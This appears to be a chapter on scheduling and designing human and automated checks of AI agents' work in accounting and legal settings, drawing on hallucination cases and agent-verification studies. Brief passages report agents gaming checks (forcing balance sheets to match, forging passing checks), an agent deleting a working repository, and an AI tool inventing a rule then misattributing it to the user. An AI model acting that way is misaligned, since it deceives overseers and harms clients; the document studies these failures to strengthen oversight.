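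Some runs also need closer supervision than others. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) used an automated monitor to advise a software agent at fixed intervals on 300 bug-fixing tasks. Without the monitor, the agent had failed 155 of them. It solved 37 of those when the monitor inspected its work every 3 steps, but only 22 when the monitor inspected it every 15. On the 145 tasks the agent had solved alone, its success rate stayed above 88% at every interval tested, and the longest interval used a third fewer tokens than the shortest.

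A firm can't know in advance which group a run belongs to. The *Cadence* system therefore lengthens the interval between inspections after one finds no serious problem, and returns to the shortest interval after one does. People could schedule their reviews the same way, although a clean review is weak evidence that the work is sound if the reviewer misses 40% of errors.

Treating the cost of a review as fixed is another simplification. If an accountant needs five minutes to open the files and recall the client, plus two minutes for every step she checks, reviewing less often saves only some of the five-minute setups, because she still spends two minutes on each step. Zhao and colleagues show that if the whole cost is proportional to the number of steps, reviewing after every step is best. The firm should therefore use only the fixed part of the review time as c, which shortens the best spacing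 between reviews.

More frequent reviews may also be less careful, particularly if the reviewer is tired. Suppose an accountant has two minutes of review time per step. She could spend 20 minutes after every 10 steps and catch 60% of errors, or spend 10 minutes after every 5 steps. In the model, the shorter reviews are better as long as each catches more than about 35%. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of a person questioning an AI system. It finds that many small checks can work better than one check of the whole claim, but only if each is easy enough to make up for the reduced effort per check and the extra chances to fail. The study did not measure how often human reviewers make mistakes, so the firm has to measure this by planting errors.

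The formula's most serious problem is that it counts only rework inside the firm. It assumes a reviewer will eventually catch every error, but in a real run the client may act on a result that still contains one. Suppose the firm spends 100 hours on corrections and negotiations after delivering an error. With an error rate of 2% per step, the chance of at least one error in the five extraction steps is 9.6%. A review that catches 60% of these would save an average of almost six hours per run, if no later review would have caught them. That would justify far more than 20 minutes of checking, regardless of where the formula places the next review.

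The formula is therefore best used to set the longest gap between reviews that the firm will accept. Within that limit, reviews should come where mistakes are easiest to see and before any irreversible action.

### Spending a limited review budget

At each checkpoint, the reviewer also has to decide which items to check first. The obvious choice is those most likely to be wrong, but Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, argue that this can waste time on errors the reviewer can't fix. They rank each answer by:

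review value = (chance it is wrong × ease of correction × impact) / review cost

In the due-diligence case, suppose the accountant can correct either of two items in ten minutes. A disputed cost has a 50% chance of being wrong and would change the price by 0.8 million. The building gain has a 20% chance of being wrong but would change the price by 9.6 million. The expected correction is 0.04 million per minute for the cost and 0.19 million for the gain, so she should check the gain first.

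Park and colleagues tested their ranking on 720 answers to questions about financial reports and scientific claims. Half were correct, and the researchers had inserted errors into the other half. If reviewers could check only 20% of the answers, even a perfect ranking would leave 60% of the wrong ones unreviewed. Ranking by risk alone left 60.5% unreviewed, almost the same as the 60.0% left by ranking by review value.

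However, the two rankings selected different errors. The review-value ranking found about 102 errors that a fixed rule could correct using the available evidence, compared with 43 for the risk ranking. After the researchers removed these correctable errors, 71.6% of wrong answers remained with the review-value ranking and 88.1% with the risk ranking.

The review-value ranking produced those extra corrections and caught nearly all the altered numbers, but it caught none of the answers that overstated the scope of the evidence. When the researchers weighted the unreviewed errors by severity, this ranking did worse than ranking by risk. A firm that copied it unchanged could correct figures very well and still miss the wrong conclusions that matter most.

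The experiment also used no human reviewers, and the researchers chose the scores for impact and ease of correction themselves. When they raised the inputs to the ease score by 0.2, the advantage disappeared. The idea is still useful, but a firm should set its own scores and reserve some review time for serious errors that are hard to correct. An accountant may be able to resolve the building gain by asking the company one question, even though no fixed rule could.

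### Actions that pass separately and fail together

A check can also fail because the reviewer sees too little of the process. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) gives an example from PwC, a consulting firm that advises clients on such controls. The example is an illustration rather than a documented case.

In the example, a technology company uses four agents in separate business systems. The first prepares quotes and closes sales, the second records the revenue, the third buys outside services needed to fulfil the contract, and the fourth updates sales commissions. Each agent has permission for everything it does and passes every access review. After nine months, an internal audit finds 87 deals on which the commission was higher than the profit left after outside costs.

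A hypothetical sale brings in 100,000, outside services cost 92,000 and the salesperson earns a commission of 10,000. Each amount could follow the rules of its own system even though the company loses 2,000. A person who approved each action separately would have no reason to object.

To solve this, the company needs a checkpoint before it pays the commission, where a reviewer sees the revenue, outside costs and commission together. More checkpoints inside the four systems would not solve the problem. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend giving each transaction a shared identifier across all the systems, and testing the agents' combined permissions as well as each agent's own. They also recommend keeping an inventory of agents, monitoring them continuously and controlling changes to the software that coordinates them.

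The same problem exists inside a single run. Each phase of the due-diligence work is consistent with the one before it, so reviewers who approve each phase separately could approve them all. At least one reviewer has to trace a large figure from the company's accounts to the price.

### Checkpoints for the due-diligence report

With a 60% detection rate, the spacing formula gives a maximum gap of about nine steps. Reviews after steps 9 and 18 would meet this limit, but the first would come partway through the adjustments, after the agent had started using the wrong label. Four reviews at natural breaks in the work are better. The times are assumptions.

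| Checkpoint | What the reviewer checks | Time |
|---|---|---|
| After step 2 | The brief as the agent received it, and the plan | 10 minutes |
| After step 7 | Every income item above 0.1 million, against the company's records | 40 minutes |
| After step 12 | Each adjustment and the reason for it | 20 minutes |
| Before step 20 | The report, its recipient and the path of the largest figures from source to price | 30 minutes |

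The longest gap between checkpoints is seven steps. The accountant spends the most time at the checkpoint after step 7, because she can compare the label with the sale itself there. No one reviews the valuation separately after step 16, since software can check the multiplication. The partner's review before step 20 covers both delivery and the irreversible action of sending the report.

The evidence check after step 7 is the checkpoint most likely to catch the building gain. Suppose the accountant has a 60% chance of catching the error there. Later reviewers see figures that agree with each other, so assume their chances are only 30% after step 12 and 10% before delivery. If the misses are independent, the error reaches the buyer in 25% of cases (0.4 × 0.7 × 0.9). Without the evidence check, it would reach the buyer in 63% of cases (0.7 × 0.9).

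Another late review with a 10% chance of catching the error would only reduce the 25% to 23%. If the handoff note for step 7 raised the accountant's detection rate there from 60% to 90%, the 25% would fall to about 6%. The partner would therefore gain more by improving the evidence review than by adding a fifth checkpoint.

The accountant can also change the plan during the run. If she finds a wrong label after step 7, she should check the smaller income items too before the agent starts the adjustments, because it may have repeated the mistake. If she finds nothing, the review after step 12 should still go ahead, because at a 60% detection rate she would miss four errors in ten.

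## What human reviewers need to see, and why they miss errors

The check after step 7 is the firm's best chance to catch the building gain, but the estimates so far have assumed that the accountant notices it 60% of the time. Her actual chance of noticing it depends on what material she has, how much time she has, and how much she trusts whoever prepared the work. In four recent cases from law and consulting, professionals sent out false statements that anyone could have caught by opening the original source.

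These cases can't show how often reviews fail, because they became public only when someone outside the firm caught the error. They also appear to involve people using AI tools for research and drafting, rather than agents working alone. But an agent's work goes to the same partners and associates, who review it in much the same way.

### Errors that nobody checked against the source

In *Lacey v. State Farm* (C.D. Cal. 2025), a California insurance dispute, two law firms represented the plaintiff. A lawyer at Ellis George used several AI tools to outline a ten-page brief and sent the outline to K&L Gates, whose lawyers wrote the material into the brief. They didn't know that AI had produced the research, and they didn't ask. Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle part of the case, wrote in his order that apparently nobody at either firm had checked the citations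 before filing. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist.

Wilner found the problem because the brief had interested him enough to look up its sources. It attributed a long quotation that strongly supported the plaintiff's position to a real decision that did not contain it. He wrote that he had almost included the false material in his own order.

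Checking a few citations would probably have stopped the brief. If someone at K&L Gates had looked up three of the 27 citations at random, they would have had a 72% chance of finding at least one of the nine bad ones. With five citations, the chance would have been 89%. Sampling would have worked well here because a third of the citations were bad. If only one had been wrong, a sample of five would have had a 19% chance of including it.

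Deloitte's report for the Australian government was published with serious errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) commissioned it in December 2024, under a A$440,000 contract, to review the computer system that automates penalties for jobseekers. The final report of July 2025 cited academic work that does not exist and contained invented quotations attributed to a federal judge. DEWR also complained to the firm that three citations of one court case gave the number of an unrelated migration case. According to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*, Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, identified the errors as hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact.

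In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that its staff had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes. The corrected report disclosed that Deloitte had used a language model, Azure OpenAI. Fortune (2025) quoted Deloitte's position that the changes did not affect the report's findings. That may be true, but a client who finds an invented quotation has reason to wonder what else went unchecked. DEWR told Deloitte that the errors risked undermining the report's credibility. Deloitte refunded A$97,587, according to *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle*, a press release from the Australian Greens, a political party.

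Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most profitable law firms in the world, requires its lawyers to complete two training modules before they can use AI tools and to check every citation independently. In April 2026 it still filed an emergency motion containing hallucinations in a New York bankruptcy court. In a letter to the judge, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) admitted that its lawyers had not followed the AI policy and that a separate citation review had missed the errors. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, found them. It told the court that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code and cited a case that did not exist, as Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document* (2026) reported.

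The letter's list of corrections suggests that the review had problems beyond AI errors. The list has 42 entries, close to the "roughly 40" in Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026). Half of the entries concern the motion. The other half concern other filings in the case, where the firm says it found no AI errors, only slips such as wrong paragraph numbers, so its reviewers were missing ordinary human mistakes too. It is unclear whether they opened the cited cases or only checked that the citations looked right, and the remedy depends on which they did.

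### A false rule that two lawyers approved

At Pinsent Masons, a large UK law firm, a senior associate and a partner both approved a letter to the High Court that quoted an invented rule. The record is unusually complete because the firm gave the court 59 pages of a junior solicitor's conversations with the firm's AI tool. Mullen (2026) used them in *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* to reconstruct how the letter was produced. The judge made no final findings of fact, and the junior solicitor did not give evidence.

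The firm had applied to replace an insolvency practitioner who was changing jobs, and its draft order also released him from liability. On 20 March 2026, the court asked what power it had to grant that release in a liquidation. The junior asked the AI tool, which produced the wording of a rule that would have settled the matter. The output included a warning that the wording was uncertain and that the junior should check the government's legislation website. The junior emailed the rule to the senior associate without mentioning the warning or the tool.

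The senior associate had once looked for such a power herself and found none. She could have treated the new rule as suspicious for that reason, but she assumed that the junior had found something she had missed. Ten days later, the letter went out as follows:

| Time on 30 March | What happened |
|---|---|
| Shortly after noon | The junior sends the draft letter to both supervisors |
| 1.10 pm | The partner replies that it is "good to go" |
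| 2.10 pm | The senior associate approves it |
| 2.27 pm | The junior asks the tool again for the exact wording, and it again recommends checking the official text |
| 2.42 pm | The tool repeats that checking the official text is much the safest option |
| 2.51 pm | The junior sends the letter to the court |

The partner had assumed the quotation was accurate. The senior associate had only skimmed the letter because the partner had already approved it. Either of them could have looked up the rule in a minute or two, and the letter's whole argument depended on it.

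The letter also changed after they approved it. The junior removed the quotation marks around the false rule, apparently after deciding it was a paraphrase, but left the words "which provides as follows" in front of it. The senior associate did not know about the change.

When the junior asked where the quotation came from, the tool replied that the junior had supplied it, but the tool had invented the quotation on 20 March. A reviewer who asks a model where a statement came from, instead of opening the source, can get a second false answer that supports the first.

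Mullen found the error by looking up the rule, which covers who may make an application and does not mention release. No opposing lawyer would have found it, because nobody contests these applications.

| Case | Where the error entered | What it passed | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Lacey v. State Farm* | AI-generated outline | A second firm, which did not check the citations | The special master, Wilner |
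| Deloitte | References and quotations in the report | Deloitte's review process, which staff did not follow | A university academic |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Motion containing AI hallucinations | The firm's citation review | Opposing lawyers |
| Pinsent Masons | The AI tool's answer to a legal question | A senior associate and a partner | The judge, Mullen |

In three of the cases, the first attempt at a correction also failed. K&L Gates removed the two citations that Wilner had asked about and sent the brief back the same day, with about half a dozen AI errors still in it. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) dates Deloitte's first corrected version to September, but that version needed further corrections in February 2026, according to DEWR's later notice. Pinsent Masons sent a second letter claiming that the invented rule had been a summary of several provisions.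 The junior had drafted this explanation with the same AI tool, and the senior associate approved it without finding out where the original wording had come from.

Reviewers evidently treat an error that someone points out as an isolated slip. It would be safer to treat the work as unreviewed and check all of it again.

### Why reviewers accept wrong work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Pinsent Masons junior seems a clear example, having relied on the tool even while its output recommended a check. Mullen thought the junior had left almost all the thinking to the program.

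But automation bias can't explain what the two supervisors did, because neither knew that AI was involved. Each trusted a qualified colleague to have read the rule being quoted. The K&L Gates lawyers made the same assumption about the outline. In both cases, people checked AI-generated text as if a person had researched it.

Some staff would use AI without telling anyone. Accounting Today's *Humans* reports that in an EisnerAmper survey of professionals, 22.4% said they get permission before using AI, while 21.7% had no reservations about using it without permission. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a person did the work just because no one mentioned AI.

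A better packet helps only if the reviewer opens it, and often nobody checks the AI's work. Accounting Today also cites a McKinsey survey in which only 27% of respondents at organisations using generative AI said that employees review all of its content before use. About as many said that staff check 20% of it or less. David Wood, an accounting professor, estimates that 95% of the AI errors he has seen were small hallucinations that users copied without reviewing them. His estimate is informal, but the pattern he describes fits *Lacey* better than any theory of how reviewers think.

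Reviewers who do look can still miss errors when the text is fluent. The invented insolvency rule had the numbering and phrasing of a genuine one, down to the words "in an order made under this rule". Wilner noted that the false authorities in *Lacey* were not far off in describing the law. Experienced lawyers often check a draft by asking whether it sounds right, and both of these did. The building gain would pass the same test, since a profit of 7.2 million looks as plausible as one of 6 million.

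A Bloomberg column republished by Mint connects this problem to how professional firms make money. Partners earn more when they each supervise more associates. One partner can oversee ten associates by checking the points they flag as doubtful. The column argues that AI output never shows uncertainty, so the partner has to check everything.

As a rough example, suppose each of ten associates makes 100 judgements in a week and flags five of them, and the partner needs four minutes to check each one. She would spend 3 hours and 20 minutes on the 50 flagged judgements. Without flags, she would need about 67 hours to check all 1,000.

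In the Pinsent Masons transcript, the tool expressed doubt several times about the sentence that was wrong, so "never uncertain" is too strong. However, the supervisors never saw that conversation. The tool's warnings were also an unreliable guide to its errors, because elsewhere it misdescribed several provisions without expressing doubt. For example, it presented a rule about inspecting court files as a power to transfer cases. Reviewers should see every warning, but they should also check important items that have none.

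Incentives probably make this worse, though the column supports this only with an argument. A partner who catches three hallucinations looks less productive that week than one who approves work quickly, and the consequences of a missed error may not appear for years. Deadlines add to the pressure. The Sullivan & Cromwell motion was an emergency filing, and the senior associate at Pinsent Masons said that urgency had kept her from questioning the second letter.

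Manual review does sometimes catch errors. Accounting Today describes an agent-like purchasing system at a medical organisation that confused 20 boxes of gloves with 20 cases, but someone noticed before the order went through. The example comes from a director at an accounting firm, who gives few details. Unlike the lawyers, a reviewer who knows how many gloves a clinic normally uses can judge the quantity without trusting whoever prepared the order.

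### Experiments with people overseeing agents

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, Gaole He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, in a simulated environment. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. The researchers varied whether people took part in the planning, the execution, both or neither. The agent could do well when its plan was good and people stepped in where necessary during execution, but plans that merely looked plausible easily led people to misjudge how far to trust it.

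For the due-diligence report, this is a reason for reviewers to do the full evidence check at step 7 even when the plan at step 2 is good. "Extract the company's income and label each item" is a sound plan, and the agent followed it.

An agent can also ask for help, as it does in Microsoft's research system *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). The user can edit the agent's plan, interrupt the run and approve risky actions. On a set of general research questions, the system answered 30.3% correctly alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information about the task. It asked that user for help in only 10% of tasks, so a little help at the right moment can improve accuracy a lot. But the simulated user was a language model, which doesn't get tired or skim a draft because a partner has already approved it. The experiment measures the value of the extra information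 but gives little evidence of how carefully a person would supply it.

*Claude Code auto mode* (2026), a post by Anthropic, reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. A perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 93% of the requests were harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that users were careless. Judging them would require knowing how many of the harmful requests they approved.

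In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that experienced users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have switched from approving each action to watching for trouble. Watching for trouble works better in software, where tests fail visibly, than in the due-diligence case, where nothing would alert the accountant.

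None of these studies put lawyers, accountants or auditors in charge of a long piece of client work. They support asking for human input at well-chosen moments, but they don't provide a detection rate that a firm could apply to its own reviewers.

### What belongs in a review packet

A review packet is the information a reviewer receives at a checkpoint. It should fit on about a page, link to the documents behind it, and contain six things.

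A review packet should open with the decision the reviewer has to make. A reviewer told "Please review the attached extraction" may only give it a general read, whereas one asked "Will each of these items recur next year?" has to look at the items to answer. The partner at Pinsent Masons received a letter to approve. If he had been asked "Does rule 12.37(5) contain these words?", he would have had to open the rule or knowingly sign without checking it.

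Reviewers next need to see what has changed since the last check, because nobody has approved those changes yet. Software should list the changes by comparing the stored versions, because an agent's own account may omit the ones it made by accident.

The packet should then list the assumptions from the agent's register that affect the result, and show how the result would change if each were wrong. The reviewer can start with the assumption that would change it most.

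Each material figure or quotation needs a link that opens the original at the right place. A citation alone isn't enough, because a false one looks the same as a true one, and the reviewer still has to find the document. The link should lead to the client's record or the official text, never to the agent's own extract.

Contrary evidence is the hardest part to fill in, because a blank field may only mean that the agent didn't notice any. An independent search by a person, or by one of the automated checks described in the next section, is more useful than asking the agent whether it has doubts.

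Finally, the packet should list what nobody has checked. The AI tool at Pinsent Masons in effect supplied such an entry when it reported that it could not verify the rule's wording. The harness can produce much of this list by comparing the files in the project folder with those the agent opened. The list should also include, word for word, any warning that the agent or its tools gave during the run, so that nobody can leave it out before the packet reaches the reviewer.

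### A packet for step 7

In the due-diligence case, suppose the project folder holds 60 files and the agent opened 14 of them. The accountant would receive this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Will each income item above 0.1 million recur next year? Step 8 cannot start until you answer. |
| Changes since the check after step 2 | Brief and plan unchanged. New table of extracted figures, with total profit of 7.2 million. |
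| Largest item to decide | 1.2 million from the sale of a building |
| Sources | Annual accounts: income statement and note 9. Cash flow statement. (Each links to the page.) |
| Your answer | Recurring / one-off, with the page you relied on |
| Assumption in the agent's table | Hidden until you answer |
| Effect on the price | 9.6 million lower if the item is one-off |
| Contrary evidence | Hidden until you answer |
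| Not checked | 46 files, including the board minutes. Income items below 0.1 million. Nobody has asked the company about the sale. |
| Warnings during the run | None |

The accountant opens note 9, sees that the company sold a building and marks the item "one-off". The packet then shows the agent's label, "recurring", along with the contrary evidence from the handoff note, and the run stops because the two labels differ.

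Hiding the agent's label makes the accountant form her own view before she sees one she might simply accept. But she then can't use the agent's reasoning to work faster, and on a routine item the agent may well have been right. The firm could hide the label only on the few items that would change the price most. The contrary evidence stays hidden so that she has to open the accounts. If the packet always included that evidence, she could fill in the form without checking them, and she would miss the error when the evidence field was blank.

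Much of this material can come from the handoff note in step 7. But that note is a full record of an item for the next worker, while the packet is for one person who has to make a decision, so forty complete notes would not make a good packet.

The list of unchecked files matters even when every label is right. The board minutes might mention a second building that the company plans to sell, or a large customer that is about to leave. The accountant can't review 46 more files in 40 minutes, but she can ask for the two or three that might change the answer.

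### Making sure that reviewers keep checking

The cases suggest that policies and training, the usual response to a failed review, aren't enough. Sullivan & Cromwell's tracked training told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", and Pinsent Masons' policy required a qualified person to check all client work produced with AI. Neither measure stopped the error at its firm, although nobody knows how many other errors they had prevented. A firm needs a way to tell whether a check took place, because an approval looks the same whether or not it did.

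The cases give the most support to opening the original source. Wilner and Mullen both found false law this way, in a brief and a letter, after the firms that wrote them had missed it. The firm can require the reviewer to record the page she relied on, as the packet does, and the harness can hold the work if she never opened the link. These steps don't prove that she read the page carefully, but they rule out the most common failure, in which nobody looks at the source.

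For figures, the equivalent is a fresh calculation that starts from the company's own accounts. If the accountant adds up the recurring income there, she gets 6 million and has to explain a gap of 1.2 million. She would miss the error if she only multiplied the agent's earnings by 8 again. Recalculating everything would defeat the purpose of using an agent, so she might recalculate only the one or two totals on which the price depends.

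Planted errors show whether reviewers are paying attention. The pilot already uses them to estimate the accountant's detection rate, and a firm can continue the test by occasionally altering an entry in a live packet. The harness must keep the original entry and restore it before the run continues, because a forgotten test error would be as harmful as a real one. At one planted error in every five packets, a firm would need 100 packets to collect 20 results, which would still leave a wide margin of uncertainty. Tests on old projects are quicker, though reviewers may be more careful when they know they are being tested.

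If planted errors resemble the ones agents make, they are good evidence of how many errors a reviewer catches. Misplaced decimal points are easy to insert and spot, and a reviewer could find every one while missing misclassified gains. None of the experiments above tested whether planted errors also make people more careful.

A second signature protects against errors much less than it appears to if the second reviewer relies on the first. Suppose each of two reviewers catches 60% of errors. If they work independently, both miss an error 16% of the time. If the second reviewer only skims the document because a colleague has approved it, and catches 10%, both miss an error 36% of the time, barely better than the 40% for one reviewer alone. Something similar happened at Pinsent Masons, except that the first reviewer had not checked the rule either.

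Separate sign-offs can avoid this by giving each person a different question. The accountant confirms that the labels match the company's records. The partner confirms that the conclusion follows and traces one large figure back to its source herself. Neither should see the other's approval until she has recorded her own. Putting a name beside each question also makes it harder for either person to assume the other has checked it.

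An approval should also apply to one exact version of the work. When the accountant signs, the harness can calculate a short code from the file's contents, and changing even one character changes the code. If the agent or a colleague edits the file afterwards, the codes no longer match and the harness sends the file back to her. At Pinsent Masons, this would have stopped the letter at 2.51 pm and returned it to the senior associate, who would have seen that the quotation marks were gone and could have asked why.

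## Automated checks between human reviews

The accountant has 40 minutes for the evidence check after step 7, which is not enough time to read all 60 files in the project folder. Software can test every figure in those files after each step, without waiting for her. Some automated checks establish a narrow fact, such as whether a column adds up, but others give only a model's opinion, which may be wrong for the same reason as the agent's work.

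### What each kind of check can establish

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | One exact property, such as that a ledger balances or a cited case exists | Everything the test doesn't cover |
| Fresh comparison with the source | The figure or quotation matches the original | Unopened documents, and judgements the source doesn't state |
| Separate judge | Another model found no problem | Errors that both models would make |
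| Agent rechecking its own work | The agent reached the same view twice | Errors that follow from its own assumptions |

A fixed test is a rule that software applies the same way every time, without using a model. It takes little computation and is reliable, but narrow. Looking up the citations in *Lacey* would have exposed the two cases that did not exist, but not the long quotation that the brief attributed to a real decision. To catch that, software would have had to search the decision for the quoted words. Even that search can't establish that a genuine quotation supports the argument.

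Whether an automated check catches an error also depends on which text it examines. At Pinsent Masons, comparing the quoted rule with the official text would have stopped the letter, unless the software examined only text in quotation marks, because the junior had removed the marks.

In the due-diligence case, the obvious fixed tests all pass, because the error is in a label and the totals still agree. A better test would flag any income item above 0.1 million that does not appear in the two previous years. Someone could then decide whether the building gain is a one-off, which the flag alone doesn't prove.

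The harness should run these tests itself, because an agent can change the work to pass a test, as happened when agents forced balance sheets to match. Rahman and colleagues also found agents that forged a passing check, mostly in open-ended tasks with no automatic check to expose the forgery. Rules can also be too narrow. In the same study's audit for unsafe actions, such as deleting data the task did not require the agent to touch, a simple text-pattern search missed 77% of the 65 actions that a full reading identified.

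To check the agent's table, a second model extracts the same figures from the client's records without seeing the table, and software compares the two sets. Suppose each model misreads 2% of figures. If their mistakes are independent, both misread the same figure only 0.04% of the time, and the comparison misses the error only if they misread it in the same way. Their mistakes are not independent when both read the same ambiguous note, though, so the check catches fewer errors than this calculation suggests.

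### Independent review compared with self-checking

In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 17 ways of adding checks to an agent's run. They ran seven coding models on 31 text-terminal tasks and about 30 software repairs, with three attempts at each. Without added checks, the agents solved about 55% of the terminal tasks and 71% of the repairs.

In most of the designs, the agent checked its own work. The harness told it at the start to verify the result, reminded it during the run, or sent it back to check again when it tried to finish. In the other four, a separate judge reviewed the work before the harness accepted it. The judge started with a fresh context and could run its own tests but could not change the work. It reported problems to the agent, which fixed them.

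| Added check | Gain on terminal tasks (points) | Gain on software repair (points) | Cost on terminal tasks, relative to no added check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | 1.2 to 3.3 | −1.1 to 3.9 | 1.03–1.08 |
| Reminders during the run | 3.5 to 5.4 | −0.3 to 3.6 | 0.90–1.12 |
| Self-check before finishing | 0.7 to 6.0 | −0.5 to 6.2 | 1.60–1.76 if the harness rejects the first attempt to finish |
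| Review by a separate judge | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13–1.25 |

On software repair, the best self-check performed nearly as well as the best independent review, but it added about 50% to the cost of an ordinary run, while independent review added at most 4%. Part of the difference comes from model prices, because the main agent does the self-check, while a fairly cheap model, Qwen3.7-Plus, did all the independent reviews.

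One task involved translating a program into Python from COBOL, an old business programming language. The agent tested its program on valid and invalid transactions, and the program passed. The judge then tried a subtraction with a negative result, a case the agent had not thought to test, and found that the new program wrote a minus sign where the old one left it out. After the judge reported the problem, the agent reproduced and fixed it.

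Self-checks can also do damage. On another task, an agent told to verify its work deleted a working repository to prepare for a further test and failed the task, which it passed without that instruction.

The study can't show why the separate judge did better, because the judge was always a different model from the agent and also had not built up the agent's assumptions during the run. A firm that opens a new session of the same model gets only the fresh context, and Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

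Extra reviews helped, but with diminishing returns. On the terminal tasks, one round of review gave 62.7% accuracy, two gave 65.6% and four gave 66.1%. When four judges worked separately and the harness combined their findings before the agent made any changes, accuracy was 65.8%, at 19% lower total cost than four rounds.

### How much of the run the judge should read

A judge can read only the task requirements and the agent's changes, or also the full record of the run. The comparison included a third set of tasks, in which agents built visual products such as games and data explorers. People compared each product with one made without added checks, not knowing which was which. Scores for these tasks are the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

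| What the judge read | Terminal tasks | Software repair | Visual products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements and changes | +5.9, +6.9 | +5.1, +6.6 | +21.2, +23.8 |
| Requirements, changes and full record | +8.4, +9.5 | +6.1, +3.9 | +13.2, +21.6 |

Each cell has two figures because Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of the judge's instructions. The shorter material was clearly better only for visual products, the full record was better for terminal tasks, and the software results were mixed. Zhang and colleagues still recommend the shorter material, because the full record raised the judge's cost by 29–43% on the coding tasks without consistently improving results.

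The study did not test why the shorter material sometimes worked better. The agent's explanations in the full record might persuade the judge, or the record's length might make important evidence harder to find. But neither reason fits the results on the terminal tasks, where the full record may have helped by showing which commands the agent had run.

On the coding tasks, the judge worked either from the requirements alone or from both the requirements and the agent's claims about its work. Leaving out the claims gave better results in three of four comparisons, by 1.0 to 1.5 points. The differences are small, but they fit the advice to hide the agent's label from the accountant until she has answered.

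For professional work, the judge would need more than the "requirements and changes". The agent's table contains an amount of 1.2 million and the word "recurring", and nothing in the brief contradicts either, so the judge also needs the company's accounts to check them.

### Judges that reject correct work

A judge that rejects everything catches every error, but it is useless because it also rejects every correct answer. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, measured both error detection and mistaken rejections on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered each problem once, and three reviewers then assessed the same answers without seeing the solutions. When a reviewer rejected an answer, the original model could revise it once.

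| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| The same model | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| Mid-sized model from another developer | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Weak model | 4% | 0% | 52% |

The same model found the most errors, but its 59 rejections led to nine repairs, while 28 rejections by the model from another developer led to 12. The weak reviewer changed no answers and doubled token use. The agent ignored most of the false rejections, which limited their harm.

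Tanveer calls the study a pilot, and the gap between 58% and 64% could be due to chance. The difference in false rejections is much clearer, at 18 of 52 correct answers compared with one. But a token limit cut off 16% of the reviews by the other developer's model, and the study counted those as acceptances, which could have hidden some false and some correct rejections.

False rejections take up an accountant's time. Suppose she receives 40 income items and two are mislabeled. At the rates in this study, the same-model reviewer would flag about 15 items, including an average of 1.7 of the mislabeled ones. The other reviewer would flag about two items, including an average of 1.1 of the mislabeled ones. If a missed item could change the price by 9.6 million, she might reasonably prefer the longer list. If most items are small, checking the longer list would take time she could spend on the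 accounts.

### Finding the first mistake in a run

A judge could help the accountant most by pointing to the step where the run went wrong. Rahman and colleagues tested this with TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 runs in which people had marked the first mistake. Six leading models read each run and either identified the step with the first mistake or said there was none.

On failed runs, the best judge for software repair, Gemini 3.1 Pro, identified the exact step where the mistake occurred 26.8% of the time. The best judge for computer use, GPT-5.5, did so 32.3% of the time. When answers within three steps of the mistake were counted, the best results were 48.7% for software and 54.2% for computer use. A judge's answer may therefore help a reviewer decide where to start reading, but a firm shouldn't rely on it to choose which step to correct.

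Deciding whether a run contains a mistake at all should be easier, but on the computer-use runs the best judge did only slightly better than one that flagged every run would have. Its F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of flags that were right, was 88.2%. Flagging every run would have scored about 86%, because three-quarters of the runs had failed.

On the software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but its published scores imply that it also flagged about 55% of the correct runs. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged only about 17% of the correct runs, but it caught only 32% of the failures. A firm that switches judges may therefore get far more false alarms, or far fewer warnings, even if the agent's work hasn't changed.

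In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or wrong, then compared these labels with those from 20 models. The best model, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human labels on 81.6% of steps but found the first error in only 65.8% of runs. The models tended to mark steps as correct and had particular trouble with neutral steps, such as a search that turned up nothing. The value of neutral steps often becomes clear only later.

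These runs are closer to advisory work than software repair is, because they included web research, questions answered from Wikipedia, and conversations with customers. In one, the agent accepted a customer's claim without using the tool that could have verified it, much as the Pinsent Masons supervisors accepted the junior's rule. Errors were harder to find in more difficult tasks. Gemini 3 Flash without extended reasoning scored 70.0% on the Wikipedia questions and 53.2% on the web research.

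However, the benchmark is weak evidence about long runs. Its task groups averaged about 3 to 16 steps per run, compared with roughly 30 for the software and computer-use runs in TRAVERSE. The 65.8% also can't be compared directly with the 26.8%, because it includes error-free runs, which count as correct if the judge finds no errors.

### How a judge can help without finding the mistake

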